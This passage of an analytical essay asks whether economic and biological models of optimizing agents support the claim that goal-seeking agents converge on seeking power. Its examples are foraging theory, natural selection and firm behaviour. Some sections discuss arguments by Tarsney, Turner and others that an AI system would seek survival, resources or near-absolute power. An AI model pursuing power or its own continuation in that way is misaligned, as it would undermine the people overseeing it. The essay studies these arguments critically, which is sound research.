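Then we restore those premises and drop maximization. Sometimes this makes little difference. Economists have long used utility maximization to explain why people buy less of a good when its price rises. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, quotes the economist Gary Becker, who showed that the result is largely independent of how people decide. Suppose shoppers each have £12 and divide it between tea and coffee at random, so that they spend an average of £6 on tea. If tea costs £1 a packet, they buy six packets on average, and if it costs £2, they buy three. The budget produces this result even if the shoppers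 have no preferences.

Some such changes affect whether the fisherman builds the boat. If he decides by tossing a coin, he builds it half the time, whatever the values of k and s. He could also do what Simon calls satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough. If he is content with an expected catch of 1 and considers fishing by hand first, he will fish by hand. If he insists on 2.5, he will build the boat when k = 3 and s = 0.9, since only the boat offers that much. A satisficer can therefore seek power without optimizing, but whether he does depends on how large a catch he insists on.

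Selection can also make boats common without anyone choosing to build them for the extra fish. Suppose each fisherman copies his father and leaves sons in proportion to his total catch. With k = 3 and s = 0.9, builders leave 2.7 sons for every 1.9 that the others leave. If one man in a hundred builds at the start, more than nine in ten will after twenty generations. At s = 0.4 the builders would dwindle instead. These results would be the same even if every fisherman were happy with one unit, because the premise that more is always better now lies in the rule that more fish mean more sons, not in the fishermen's wishes. If one unit were enough to raise a family of the usual size, and extra fish did not add sons, the men who fished by hand would leave more sons than the builders.

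If a field's argument for power-seeking still holds without assuming that actors maximize, evidence that they optimize poorly does little to weaken it, and a shared optimization model is less likely to explain the agreement between fields. If the argument depends on that assumption, it requires evidence that actors come reasonably close to the best option. In either case, the fields might still share another premise, such as a goal without limit.

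### Three ways to build power-seeking into a model

Simon mentions that political scientists who apply rational choice theory may simply assume that an actor's goal is to maximize power. Such a model could predict politicians' behavior very well, but it would not be evidence for instrumental convergence, because it assumes they want power for its own sake. To defend the model, its author would have to show that this assumption is true.

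In other models, the actor wants something else and the modeller assumes that power is the way to get it. Fixing k at a high number makes this assumption about the fisherman. The assumption may well be true, but someone has to measure how much a boat, a territory or an army helps the actor, and what the actor gives up for it. Defining power as whatever helps an actor achieve its goals hides the need for this measurement. Thorstad points out that an agent could seek power in that sense to save the whales or drink green tea, so we can't infer that it would try to disempower humanity.

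A modeller can also assume that the actor's goals are open-ended, so that no amount of success is enough. The economist's consumer has such goals, and so does the fisherman when he maximizes his catch. Open-ended goals don't make power always worth seeking, as the case of s = 0.4 shows. A long horizon similarly keeps an actor from ever having enough, since there is always more time to use what it has. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents which barely discount the future will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but Thorstad objects that they offer no extended argument for this. Settling whether real goals are open-ended would require evidence about what actors do once they have plenty, rather than evidence about how useful power is.

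### Do the extra premises hold almost everywhere?

Someone who believes in instrumental convergence could accept all this and reply that the premises are nearly always true. Most goals take time, most take resources, and few actors can be sure they already have enough. The fisherman who needs exactly one unit is a rare exception. On this view, the general claim holds even though it doesn't follow from maximization alone.

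Tarsney gives the most careful version of the reply. He assumes that an agent maximizes expected utility but very little about what it wants, except that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes. If one position offers every option that another does and more, the agent can't do worse there and might do better. He argues that survival is usually like this, because an agent that stays alive can typically do nothing and get the outcome that would have followed its death. Free information is similar, since the agent can ignore it. And if money or computing power would improve the agent's prospects whatever its goals were, it will accept at least a small risk to get them.

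This is a good argument for seeking survival, information and resources when doing so means giving up little. It applies less well to the boat, which means giving up a season's catch. Tarsney concedes that most real choices, like this one, open some possibilities and close others.

The example also partly supports Tarsney's view that near-absolute power is a special case. With k = 1,000, the fisherman should build even if he has only a one in five hundred chance of seeing the next season. But he still shouldn't if he needs only one unit, and Tarsney makes the same exception for agents whose prospects are already very good without power, or for whom seeking it would have serious downsides. He thinks we may learn relatively little from the claim in a world of many competing actors, none of which can hope to come close to absolute power.

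His argument also assumes that we know almost nothing about the agent's goals. That is reasonable for an unfamiliar machine, although he says he has not argued that the goals of real AI systems will be anything close to random. It is a strange assumption to make about a great tit or a supermarket chain, whose goals we can study directly. If we find that most great tits and supermarkets have goals that reward accumulation, we will have learned something about them that we could not have derived from a general argument about maximizers.

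Another defence of the premises is that something pushes actors towards them. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* accepts that any behaviour maximizes some utility function but still defends the claim in its title. The claim is more plausible given how developers train machines. They often grade a system on results, and a system that kept returning to where it started would score poorly, so training would tend to remove the habit. This could explain why machines come to pursue outcomes, but it leaves open how much they would seek, for how long, and what they would give up to get it.

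The disagreement is therefore largely quantitative. Tarsney says it would be most interesting to know how likely an agent is to seek power when it has only a limited chance of success and would lose a lot if it failed. He leaves that calculation to others because it depends on which goals the agent is likely to have and what it would have to give up to seek power. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

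## Do evolutionary models say that organisms gather all they can?

Evolutionary biologists measure things that give an animal more control over what happens to it, such as the food it finds, the fat it carries, the size of its territory and which rivals give way to it. They seldom call these things power. Their optimization models, which they call optimality models, rarely predict that an animal will get as much of them as it can. A typical model predicts when a bird will leave a bush that still has berries on it.

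### How biologists build an optimality model

An optimality model in biology has the usual parts. Biologists call the options a strategy set and the objective a currency, and a typical constraint is the time it takes to fly between bushes. In a 1978 review of the method, Maynard Smith added an assumption that biologists often leave unstated, which is that offspring resemble their parents closely enough for the best strategy to spread.

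Ideally the currency would be fitness. But Pyke (2019), in *Optimal Foraging Theory*, says it is hard even to imagine an experiment that varies how long animals stay at a patch of food and measures the effect on their fitness. So biologists use a substitute, most often the net rate of energy intake. Pyke finds this reasonable for an animal that drinks nectar, does little else while feeding and has no predators to worry about. It is much less reasonable for an animal that may eat toxins or be eaten.

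A model's prediction can depend on its choice of currency. Suppose a small bird can feed at a site that always gives it 8 units of energy before dark, or at one that gives it 4 or 12 with equal probability. Both average 8, so a bird that maximizes its average intake has no reason to prefer either. But if it needs 7 units to survive the night, it should choose the steady site, and if it needs 10, the variable one. Pyke mentions models of this kind, in which the animal minimizes its risk of falling short. Like the fisherman who needs only one unit of fish, such an animal gains nothing from food beyond its target.

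Biologists usually assume, rather than test, that animals optimize. Pyke describes the maximization of fitness as a fundamental assumption of foraging theory, while allowing that evolution may not have reached the maximum yet. Maynard Smith defended this approach by arguing that a study tests the modeller's particular guesses about currency, constraints and heredity, not the general idea that nature optimizes. This is a sensible way to do research, just as a mechanic sensibly takes the laws of physics for granted while she works out why a car won't start. But if biologists always blame failed predictions on the currency or the constraints, they can't count successful predictions as evidence that animals optimize.

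### When to leave a half-eaten patch

In the 1970s the ecologist Eric Charnov worked out how long an animal should stay at a patch of food that it is gradually emptying. Under his marginal value theorem, the animal should leave when its rate of intake in the patch drops to its average rate for the whole habitat, counting travel time.

Suppose a patch holds 10 units of food, and that after time t an animal has eaten 10t/(t + 4) of them. The first mouthfuls come quickly and the last ones very slowly. If it takes time T to reach the next patch, the animal's average rate of intake is

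R = 10t / [(t + 4)(t + T)].

The animal's feeding rate after time t in the patch is 40/(t + 4)². Setting this equal to its average rate over travel and feeding time gives 4(t + T) = t(t + 4), so t² = 4T, and the best stay is t = 2√T. When T = 4, the animal should leave after 4 units of time, when it has eaten 5 units of food and left 5 behind.

| Travel time | Best stay | Share of patch eaten | Food per unit of time |
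|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 1.11 |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 0.63 |
| 9 | 6 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 16 | 8 | 67% | 0.28 |

An animal that maximizes its rate of intake will leave a patch before it has eaten all the food there, and will leave more behind when the next patch is close. It also passes up food in MacArthur and Pianka's model of diet. If a bird finds a beetle after every 3 seconds of searching, and each beetle takes 2 seconds to eat and contains 10 units of energy, the bird gets 2 units a second from beetles alone. An ant that takes 2 seconds to eat and contains 3 units yields only 1.5 units a second, so the bird should ignore ants.

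This restraint in each patch lets the animal eat more food in total. With T = 4, an animal that leaves each patch after 4 units of time, when half the food is still there, visits ten patches in 80 units of time and eats 50 units of food. If it stays for 12 units of time, it eats three-quarters of the food in each patch but visits only five patches and eats 37.5 units. The reasoning depends on the animal having other patches to visit, and Dunning's *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models* names repeated visits to patches as an important assumption of some of these models.

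The theorem also doesn't predict whether an animal will ever have enough, because an animal that maximizes its rate of intake while it feeds could still stop at any point. Illius and colleagues (2002) point out in *Evolution of the control of food intake* that biologists have done relatively little research on when an animal should stop foraging. That question matters more for instrumental convergence than how fast animals feed, because it concerns whether their appetite for resources has a limit. Most of foraging theory's successes are about how animals get food, and would hold even if every animal stopped at a modest amount.

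### How well the predictions hold

Early tests of the theory were encouraging. Researchers at Oxford put birds in aviaries with artificial patches of food, and Pyke reports that the birds spent less time in each patch when the habitat was richer and more when travelling between patches took longer. In Richard Cowie's experiment on great tits, the average times also agreed well with the predictions once he allowed for the energy the birds used in flying and searching.

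A larger set of tests fits the predictions less well. Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, surveyed studies of patch use in animals from wasps to ibex. He could compare the animals' behaviour with the predicted optimum in 26 studies, and in 23 of them the animals missed it. They mostly stayed in patches too long in 19 of the 23, mostly left too early in two, and erred about equally in both directions in the other two. Measurement error alone would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided result. Nonacs accepted the original studies' calculations without checking them, so some of the individual verdicts may be wrong.

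Many of the misses were small. Ruddy ducks in a pool came close to the prediction and usually missed it by staying too long. Bluegill sunfish that had to swim between four equally stocked patches stayed 4% to 157% longer than the theorem predicts, depending on conditions. In one laboratory experiment, 11 of 12 starlings stayed exactly as long as predicted. The list also includes Cowie's great tits, which more often stayed too long. Pyke counts the same experiment as a success because he looks at averages and the direction of the effects. He says the field has done well with qualitative predictions and less well with quantitative ones.

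An animal that stays too long in each patch gets less food overall. In the example above, an animal that stays for 8 units of time instead of 4 gets more from each patch but about 11% less per unit of time.

Nonacs thinks the theorem leaves out danger and hunger. He simulated a forager that searches for prey in patches with twenty hiding places. It has a 5% chance of dying on every journey, and a predator may be waiting in any patch it enters, so a patch where it hasn't been attacked for a while is probably safer than the next one. He calculated the best behaviour for each level of energy reserves. These foragers consistently stayed in patches longer than the theorem predicts, as most of the real animals had. They also kept their reserves below the maximum they could carry, even though the model had no direct penalty for being heavy. An optimizer whose goal is survival may therefore store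 much less food than it could.

Real animals also give up food for safety. *The Many Faces of Fear*, a study of how predators affect their prey without killing them, describes young bluegill that leave open water for shallows with poorer food, where largemouth bass are less of a threat. Grasshoppers switch from nutritious grasses to poorer plants to avoid spiders. One rule is to feed where the risk of death per unit of food is lowest. If open water offers 10 units of food a day with a 2% risk of death, and the shallows offer 4 units with a 0.4% risk, the fish should stay in the shallows.

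Tests of the diet model have also had mixed results. In *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, researchers offered birds two types of prey in random order at four rates. The birds ate the better type 95% of the time. When it was scarce, they usually ate the poorer type too, as the model predicts. When the better type was common enough that the model predicts they should refuse the poorer one, they became choosier in 67% of cases but never gave up the poorer type completely.

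A 2001 review by Andrew Sih and Bent Christensen found that the model does worse when the prey can move. *Increasing availability of palatable prey induces predator-dependence and increases predation on unpalatable prey* gives their two explanations. First, researchers often time how long a predator takes to eat its prey but forget to include the chase. Second, what a predator eats may depend mainly on which prey it manages to catch, in which case a biologist could mistake prey that is easy to catch for prey the predator prefers.

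### The dispute over adaptation

Nonacs saved the idea of an optimal forager by giving the forager different aims and dangers. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had complained about this habit in 1979, in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. They accused their colleagues of dividing an organism into separate traits, inventing a use for each and inventing another whenever the first turned out to be wrong. Spandrels are the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up a dome. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fit these spaces beautifully, but the spaces exist only because the dome rests on arches. Gould and Lewontin argued that many traits are similarly by-products of an animal's development, and that others spread by chance.

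If they were right, a male might attack its neighbours because the hormones that help it to mate also make it aggressive, whether or not the attacks benefit it. Aggression would then be common without being a useful means to an end.

*Optimal Foraging and Adaptational Hypotheses*, from UC Santa Cruz, reports that Gould and Lewontin's attack prompted a flurry of work in behavioural ecology, especially on foraging. In *Constraints on Perfection*, Dawkins tried to narrow the dispute. He set aside the many genetic changes that biochemists had shown may make no difference to the body. The dispute, he wrote, was about whether to assume that selection produced the traits that are large enough to see and ask questions about. Even a defender of adaptation can accept that selection lags behind changes in the environment, as when a hedgehog rolls up in front of a car. But foraging is a hard case for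 Gould and Lewontin, because a bird that feeds badly in January may die within a day or two. The argument for optimal feeding is therefore much stronger than any general argument that animals are optimal.

The dispute was still bitter in 1987, when Pierce and Ollason published *Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time*.

Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism*, proposed testing adaptationism one trait at a time. They distinguish the weak claim that selection had some influence on a trait from the strong claim that the trait is optimal and selection alone is enough to explain it. To test the strong claim, a biologist builds a "censored" model, in which selection is the only evolutionary force, and checks whether it predicts the trait accurately. The prediction should hold for each individual in its own circumstances, not just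 on average. Adaptationism is true as a general thesis if most traits pass this test.

Several of the studies in Nonacs's survey would have trouble passing this test. The horned lizards stayed at ant colonies for close to the right time on average, but individual lizards differed a great deal. The starlings did much better, because nearly every bird matched the prediction. *Optimality Explanations* objects that treating optimality models as censored causal accounts misdescribes how they explain. Still, Orzack and Sober's procedure allows a biologist to find that a trait is not optimal, which Maynard Smith's was not designed to do.

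The obvious rival theory is satisficing, which holds that animals settle for good enough. Nonacs and Dill reject it, arguing that it is either trivial or a special case of optimal foraging, and that nobody could refute it. They are right that satisficing fits anything if we may choose the animal's standard after watching it feed. But optimality has the same weakness if we may choose the currency afterwards, as we did for the man in the car park. They also point out that foraging theory already generates plenty of competing hypotheses. But these are all about what the animal optimizes, so testing them against one another can't show that it optimizes nothing.

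Animals that follow simple rules could also produce some of this evidence. When John Krebs and his colleagues let chickadees search artificial pine cones for food, the birds left a cluster of cones after a certain time without a catch, and they gave up sooner where food was more plentiful. A bird could follow that rule without calculating its average rate of intake. In *Foraging Theory*, the standard book on the subject, Stephens and Krebs (1986) treat such rules of thumb as a constraint and ask which rule would serve an animal best. The optimization then happens in the process that gave the bird its rule, rather than in the bird's own decisions.

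### Does selection maximize fitness?

That process may not maximize fitness either. The textbook example is sickle-cell disease. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do best, because they resist malaria without getting the disease. Suppose their fitness is 1, that of people with no copy is 0.9, and that of people with two copies is 0.2. Selection will then hold the gene at a frequency of about 11%, and only about 20% of people will have the best combination. Further selection won't raise that share, because when both parents have one copy, on average a quarter of their children inherit two copies and another quarter inherit none.

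Competition causes a different problem, because it can lead selection to make organisms worse off on average. In a forest of short trees, each tree might get 10 units of energy. A tall tree among short ones gets 12, because it takes its neighbours' light, and a short tree among tall ones gets 3. When all the trees are tall, each gets 7, because they share the light equally again but have used energy to grow taller trunks. Tall trees do better than short ones whatever their neighbours are like, so they take over, and the average falls from 10 to 7. A model in which selection always increases some fixed score, such as the rate of population growth, works only if the population affects its own environment in particularly simple ways.

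Trees do not have to choose their height, just as the fishermen who copied their fathers did not have to choose boats for the extra fish. The outcome still depends on how many resources a tree uses to grow its trunk. If trunks use so much that a tall tree among tall ones gets only 2 units, short trees survive, and eventually two-thirds of the forest's trees are tall.

The biologist Alan Grafen thinks people disagree about fitness maximization because they mean different things by it. He argues that when the terms are properly defined, selection does lead towards it in a very strong sense. To show this, he connects the equations for changing gene frequencies with a description of individuals that choose the best strategy open to them. The philosopher Jonathan Birch replies that these connections don't establish that a population will reach the optimum or stay there. He recommends looking for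 maximization principles that hold under particular conditions, then checking whether those conditions held when a given trait evolved.

Samir Okasha, another philosopher, adds that an organism can be treated as an agent only if its parts work towards a single goal. They usually do, but some male house mice carry a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype, which disables the sperm that lack it and so gets into about nine-tenths of their offspring instead of half. Males that inherit two copies are sterile if they survive. The DNA spreads even though it harms the mice that carry it, and the mouse as a whole can't be said to maximize any one thing.

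Grafen and his critics disagree more about general theorems than about particular cases, such as a great tit looking for caterpillars. Many genes of small effect probably influence how the bird feeds, and its best strategy depends only loosely on what other tits do. But the value of winning a fight over rank or territory depends on how everyone else fights, so the assumption that selection finds the best strategy is weakest for the behaviour that looks most like the pursuit of power.

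### Evidence that needs no optimality model

Biologists can look for that behaviour directly. In the spring of 1969 Krebs removed six pairs of great tits from a wood near Oxford. Within three days some of the remaining birds had enlarged their territories and four new pairs had moved in, many of them from hedgerows, where great tits raise fewer young. Also in 1969, Burney Le Boeuf and Richard Peterson reported that the highest-ranking 4% of male elephant seals they watched on a Californian island had fertilized 85% of the females. Neither result depends on assuming that the animals were optimizing. Together with the killings that Johnson and Thayer cite, they are good evidence that many animals compete hard for space and rank.

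Geneticists have another method that does without optimality. They measure a trait in a wild population, record which individuals survive and breed, and predict the change in the next generation from

R = h²S.

Here S is the difference between the parents' average and the whole population's, and h² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit. If the birds that breed are 2 grams heavier than average and h² is 0.5, their young should be 1 gram heavier. Joel Kingsolver and David Pfennig (2004) collected many estimates of selection and found that it favoured larger individuals in nearly four in five. Size is a rough measure of power, since bigger animals tend to win fights.

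But some animals have evolved to be smaller. The elephants that reached Sicily in the Ice Age had descendants about a metre tall. A big body needs more food and takes longer to grow, and on an island with little food and no large predators, its advantages apparently didn't make up for that.

Some lineages have lost abilities. *Pelagibacter*, one of the most abundant organisms in the sea, has a genome less than a third as long as that of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, probably because selection favoured cells that needed fewer nutrients to copy themselves. *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids, has lost even more. Chance explains much of this loss, because its populations are small and selection is too weak to stop useful genes from disappearing. In a test-tube experiment in 1967, Sol Spiegelman gave the genetic material of a virus everything it needed to copy itself and repeatedly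 moved a sample to a fresh tube, so that whatever copied fastest took over. After 74 transfers, the genetic material had lost 83% of its length and could no longer infect anything.

These organisms all live where something else supplies what they have lost, or where the drawbacks of keeping it outweigh the benefits. A defender of instrumental convergence can fairly call them special cases, but there are a great many of them, and parasites that have lost abilities their ancestors had may well be among the most common forms of life.

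Competitive animals have limits too. Frank Gill and Larry Wolf (1975) studied golden-winged sunbirds in Kenya that defend patches of flowers. The territories varied greatly in area, but each contained roughly enough nectar for one bird's daily needs. Where flowers were denser, the birds defended smaller territories. This is hard to explain if the birds seek as much nectar as they can get, rather than just enough to meet their needs.

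### Whose goal is it?

Even an animal that gathered all it could would be an odd example of instrumental convergence, which is a claim about agents with many different final goals. In an optimality model, every organism has the same final goal, fitness. If hummingbirds, wolves and oak trees all gather resources, that would show that resources help organisms reproduce across many ways of life, but not what an agent with a different final goal would do.

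In evolutionary models, even survival is instrumental, and an organism gives it up when doing so leaves more offspring. A Pacific salmon stops eating when it enters its home river, swims upstream, spawns and dies. Biologists explain this by pointing out that a salmon that saved its strength would leave fewer young.

Real animals don't have fitness as a goal. A hungry bird wants food and, so far as anyone knows, doesn't think about how many descendants it will have. Niko Tinbergen kept male sticklebacks, which turn red in the breeding season and drive other red males off their territories. When a red post van drove past the window, they tried to attack it. They reacted to the colour without working out whether the van threatened their territories.

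Psychologists have given animals much the same test that would distinguish the miser from the man saving for a house. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made them ill after they ate the pellets somewhere else. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, they pressed it less than rats that had not learned to dislike the sugar. They had been pressing because they wanted the pellets. But Adams found that after much longer training, rats kept pressing even when they no longer wanted the pellets. To run the same test on territory, researchers would have to make it worthless to its owner and see how soon the owner stopped defending it. If a bird kept singing at the boundary, we would learn what had been useful to its ancestors, but very little about what it was trying to achieve.

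## Does profit maximization lead firms to seek size and market power?

Profit maximization gives a firm a reason to seek market power if that power brings in more than it costs to get, but it gives no general reason to grow. Economists measure a firm's power partly by its size, in sales, workers or assets, and partly by its market power, which is the ability to keep prices above costs without losing too many customers. Size is often a poor guide to market power. For example, the only pub in a remote village may have more market power than a supermarket chain with thousands of workers.

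### A monopolist and a sales maximizer

Suppose a firm without rivals makes a product for £20 a unit and can sell Q units at a price of 100 − Q pounds. Its profit is

(100 − Q)Q − 20Q = 80Q − Q²,

which is highest when Q = 40. The firm charges £60 and earns £1,600. To sell a 41st unit, it would have to cut its price to £59. It would get £59 from the new customer but lose £1 on each of the other 40 units, so its revenue would rise by only £19, which is less than the unit costs to make.

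The economist William Baumol argued in *Business Behavior, Value and Growth* (1959) that managers of large firms care more about sales than profit, as long as profit is high enough to satisfy shareholders. In the same market, a firm that maximizes sales revenue sells 50 units at £50 and makes a profit of £1,500. If its shareholders insist on a profit of £1,575, it sells 45 units at £55.

| Seller | Units | Price | Revenue | Profit |
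|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit maximizer without rivals | 40 | £60 | £2,400 | £1,600 |
| Sales maximizer that must earn £1,575 | 45 | £55 | £2,475 | £1,575 |
| Sales maximizer without rivals | 50 | £50 | £2,500 | £1,500 |
| Many competing firms, taken together | 80 | £20 | £1,600 | £0 |

The sales maximizer is bigger than the profit maximizer because its managers want sales, not because they are better at maximizing. It also charges less, so it makes less use of its market power.

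A profit maximizer may still want to grow if larger firms can produce more cheaply. If a bigger plant cut the cost of each unit to £10, the firm would sell 45 units at £55 and earn £2,025, so it would pay up to £425 for the plant. Size is then an instrumental goal, but the reason is the production technology.

### Why profit makes market power attractive

When many firms compete in this market, the price falls to £20 and nobody earns more than the normal return on their money. A firm that could exclude all its rivals would earn £1,600. Its owner should therefore be willing to pay up to £1,600 for an exclusive licence.

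Merging with a rival can reduce profits. Suppose each firm chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given. Two such firms earn about £711 each. One could buy the other for £800 and then earn £1,600 alone, leaving both owners better off. But three firms earn £400 each, and if two of them merge, the merged firm earns only £711, less than the £800 they earned in total before. It cuts its output to raise the price, and the remaining rival responds by selling more. Stephen Salant, Sheldon Switzer and Robert Reynolds (1983) showed that in this model a merger is profitable only if it includes at least 80% of the firms. Real mergers may be more attractive because they can also cut costs, but a profit maximizer can still have good reason to turn down a larger share of the market.

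Some economic arguments assume that firms pursue market power instead of deriving it. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) gives an example in which businessmen maximize their returns "by any means including acquiring or extending monopoly power". From this and some facts about the industry, he derives basing-point pricing, in which rivals all calculate delivery charges from the same place and so quote a customer the same price. He adds that a prosecutor could reverse the argument by assuming that firms use this system to collude and concluding that they are conspiring. Either argument might be sound on its own, but using both would be circular.

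The assumption of profit maximization also affects what counts as evidence of power-seeking. A supermarket that sells milk below cost may be trying to drive the shop next door out of business so that it can raise prices later. Evans (2010), in *From the Editor*, notes that economic tests for such predation assume that firms maximize profit. If the supermarket's managers just like selling a lot of milk, the same low price isn't evidence that they want market power.

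The theory's treatment of shareholders looks much more like instrumental convergence. Shareholders can agree that the firm should maximize its value, whatever they plan to do with their money. Irving Fisher gave an early version of this argument in 1930. The argument may not hold when shareholders also care about how the firm makes its money. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that someone who cares about a river may prefer a firm that doesn't pollute it to one that pays a bigger dividend, since cleaning up the river afterwards could cost far more than the dividend.

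### Selection in place of calculation

In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businessmen set prices by a rule of thumb, adding up the full costs of production instead of comparing the revenue and cost of one more unit. Levallois (2008) describes the long controversy that followed in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*. Choné and Linnemer (2021) explain in *Full-cost pricing* that the rule is a mistake in a simple monopoly. If the rent on the factory goes up by £100, our monopolist should still charge £60, because no other price would bring in more money to pay it.

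Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that when the future is uncertain, a manager can't use "maximize profit" as a guide to action, because each option has many possible outcomes. If one site for a shop has higher average takings than another but a greater chance of ruin, neither can be called the profit-maximizing choice until the results are known.

He thought economists could make predictions anyway. If thousands of motorists leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations, an economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, even though none of the drivers planned their route. Similarly, if wages rise, firms that happen to employ fewer people per machine will have lower costs and be more likely to survive. The average surviving firm will then use less labour, even if no manager changed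 anything.

Econlib summarizes Alchian as saying that the surviving firms will be those that came close to maximizing profits, but his own claim was weaker. He wrote that firms survive if they make positive profits, which only requires doing better than their actual rivals, who may all be loafing. He warned that economists might be expecting too much if they expected firms to converge on the best possible action. This matters for market power because a firm without rivals can survive with profits far below the maximum. The monopolist in our example avoids a loss at any output up to 80 units, so selection puts very little pressure on it to choose 40.

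Alchian also warned against taking a firm's long life as proof of skill. He used a calculation by the mathematician Émile Borel. A million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its scores are level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, purely by chance.

Friedman made a stronger claim than Alchian, that firms behave as if they were maximizing profit. He compared them to the leaves on a tree, which are arranged as if each were trying to get the most sunlight it could, and to an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he knew the mathematics. He argued partly that selection keeps firms close to the most profitable decisions. He put more weight on the many applications of the hypothesis that had failed to contradict it, though he admitted that this record was extremely hard to document.

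As-if maximization is an awkward basis for a claim about goals. Leaves don't want sunlight, and Friedman's hypothesis leaves open what managers want.

### Does the market favour maximizers?

In 1964, the economist Sidney Winter examined what Friedman's argument from selection would require. A firm that hits on the best price by chance this year will probably miss it next year, so its expansion doesn't make good prices more common. Selection can work on habits, but only if successful firms grow and keep the same habits as they grow. Some successful firms may not grow, for example because a bakery's owner prefers free time to expanding the business.

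Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2002) built a model in which prices change as some firms grow and others shrink. Profit maximizers won, as Friedman had claimed, when firms could grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. They sometimes didn't win when firms could also raise money from investors, because a firm's growth no longer depended only on its earnings.

Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner (1999) found that an owner who maximizes the money she can expect to take out of her firm will leave only a limited cash reserve in it, which a run of bad luck will eventually use up. A firm that keeps more cash than this has a chance of lasting forever. After long enough, nearly all the surviving firms will be ones that didn't maximize profit. Selection can therefore favour holding more cash than would maximize profit.

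It can also favour size. In the earlier market with two firms, each earns £711 if both maximize profit. If one starts maximizing sales, and its rival knows this and adjusts, the sales maximizer sells 40 units, the profit maximizer sells 20, and the price is £40. The sales maximizer then earns £800 and its rival £400, because the rival sells less to keep the price from falling further. Armstrong and Huck's (2010) survey of firms' behaviour covers the benefits of hiring managers who don't aim at profit. But if both firms maximize sales, they earn only £444 each, which puts them in the same position as the tall trees.

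These models suggest that market selection sometimes favors firms that accumulate cash or customers, though they don't support a general rule that markets select profit maximizers. Such selection would help explain why large and cautious firms are common, but it wouldn't show that their managers calculated well.

### Firms that settle for enough

*A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by Richard Cyert and James March, is the fullest application of Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing to business. In their account, a firm's managers have separate targets for things like production, sales, market share and profit. When they miss a target, they look for a remedy. When they meet all of them, they stop looking and let spare staff and generous expenses build up. Such a firm will seek market share if that is one of its targets, but only until it reaches the target.

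Cyert and March tested part of their account on a department store. They found that a buyer there set ordinary prices by dividing an item's cost by 0.6 and moving to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost the store $12 was priced at $19.95. Their model of the buyer's rules predicted 188 of 197 such prices to the cent.

A defender of maximization could reasonably reply that the store may have kept the rule because it set roughly the most profitable prices. Dividing cost by 0.6 maximizes profit if a 1% increase in price reduces sales by about 2.5%, and customers may have responded in roughly that way. But it is very unlikely that they were equally sensitive to the price of every item the buyer sold.

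Evidence can settle some of these disputes, because a firm's profit appears in its accounts. Hodgson (2012) argues in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory* that evidence can refute the claim that people maximize observable payoffs, but not the claim that they maximize utility.

Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow (2019) found that most American food, drugstore and general merchandise chains charged nearly the same prices across their stores, even though some stores had much richer customers or fewer competitors. They estimated that the median chain gave up about $16 million a year in profit by not adjusting its prices to local conditions. Differences in average prices between chains were much closer to the levels that would maximize profit. So chains seem to respond to their markets overall but leave a good deal of local market power unused. The size of the loss depends on estimates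 of how customers would react, and some chains may be right to fear that shoppers would resent paying more than people in the next town.

### What managers do with room to choose

If managers value size for its own sake, they should build more when shareholders have less control over them. In the 1980s many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, which weakened one of the main threats to managers who neglected profit. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2003) found that managers protected by these laws closed fewer old plants but also built fewer new ones. Workers' wages rose, by 1% to 2% in the researchers' earlier work, while productivity and profitability fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers may care more about a quiet life than about building an empire.

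The economist John Hicks suggested something similar in 1935, when he wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller (2010) found that the takeover laws reduced firms' performance in industries with little competition but had no significant effect in competitive ones. But the evidence from these laws is weaker than it once seemed. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry (2018) re-examined nine studies that relied on them and found that the conclusions changed substantially when they accounted for court rulings, firms' existing defences and the firms that had lobbied for the laws.

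Managers sometimes pay too much to grow. Ulrike Malmendier, Enrico Moretti and Florian Peters (2018) studied contests in which two companies bid closely for the same target. The bidders' shares had performed similarly beforehand, but over the next three years the winners' shares did 24% worse than the losers'. This is hard to reconcile with skilful profit maximization, but it doesn't show whether the winning managers wanted size, because they may just have overestimated what the target was worth.

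The clearest evidence that firms seek market power comes from the drug industry. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma (2021) followed drugs in development after one company bought another. The buyer was less likely to continue a project if the new drug would compete with one it already sold, especially when it faced little other competition. They estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were "killer acquisitions", made to stop a future rival. Managers who wanted size for its own sake would have no reason to shut down projects they had just bought, so protecting profits is a much better explanation.

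### Firms that choose at random

In 1962 Gary Becker extended his argument about shoppers who choose at random to sellers, assuming only that they can't make losses indefinitely.

Suppose the monopolist in our example picks its output at random from 0 to 80 units, the range that avoids a loss, with every amount equally likely. Its average output is 40 units and its average price is £60, the same as the profit maximizer's. Its average profit is only about £1,067, because any departure from 40 units reduces profit. The output matches exactly because demand falls in a straight line. Da Silva's *Behaviorally Stretched Microeconomics* reports the more general result that output can be lower under monopoly than under competition even if firms don't maximize profit.

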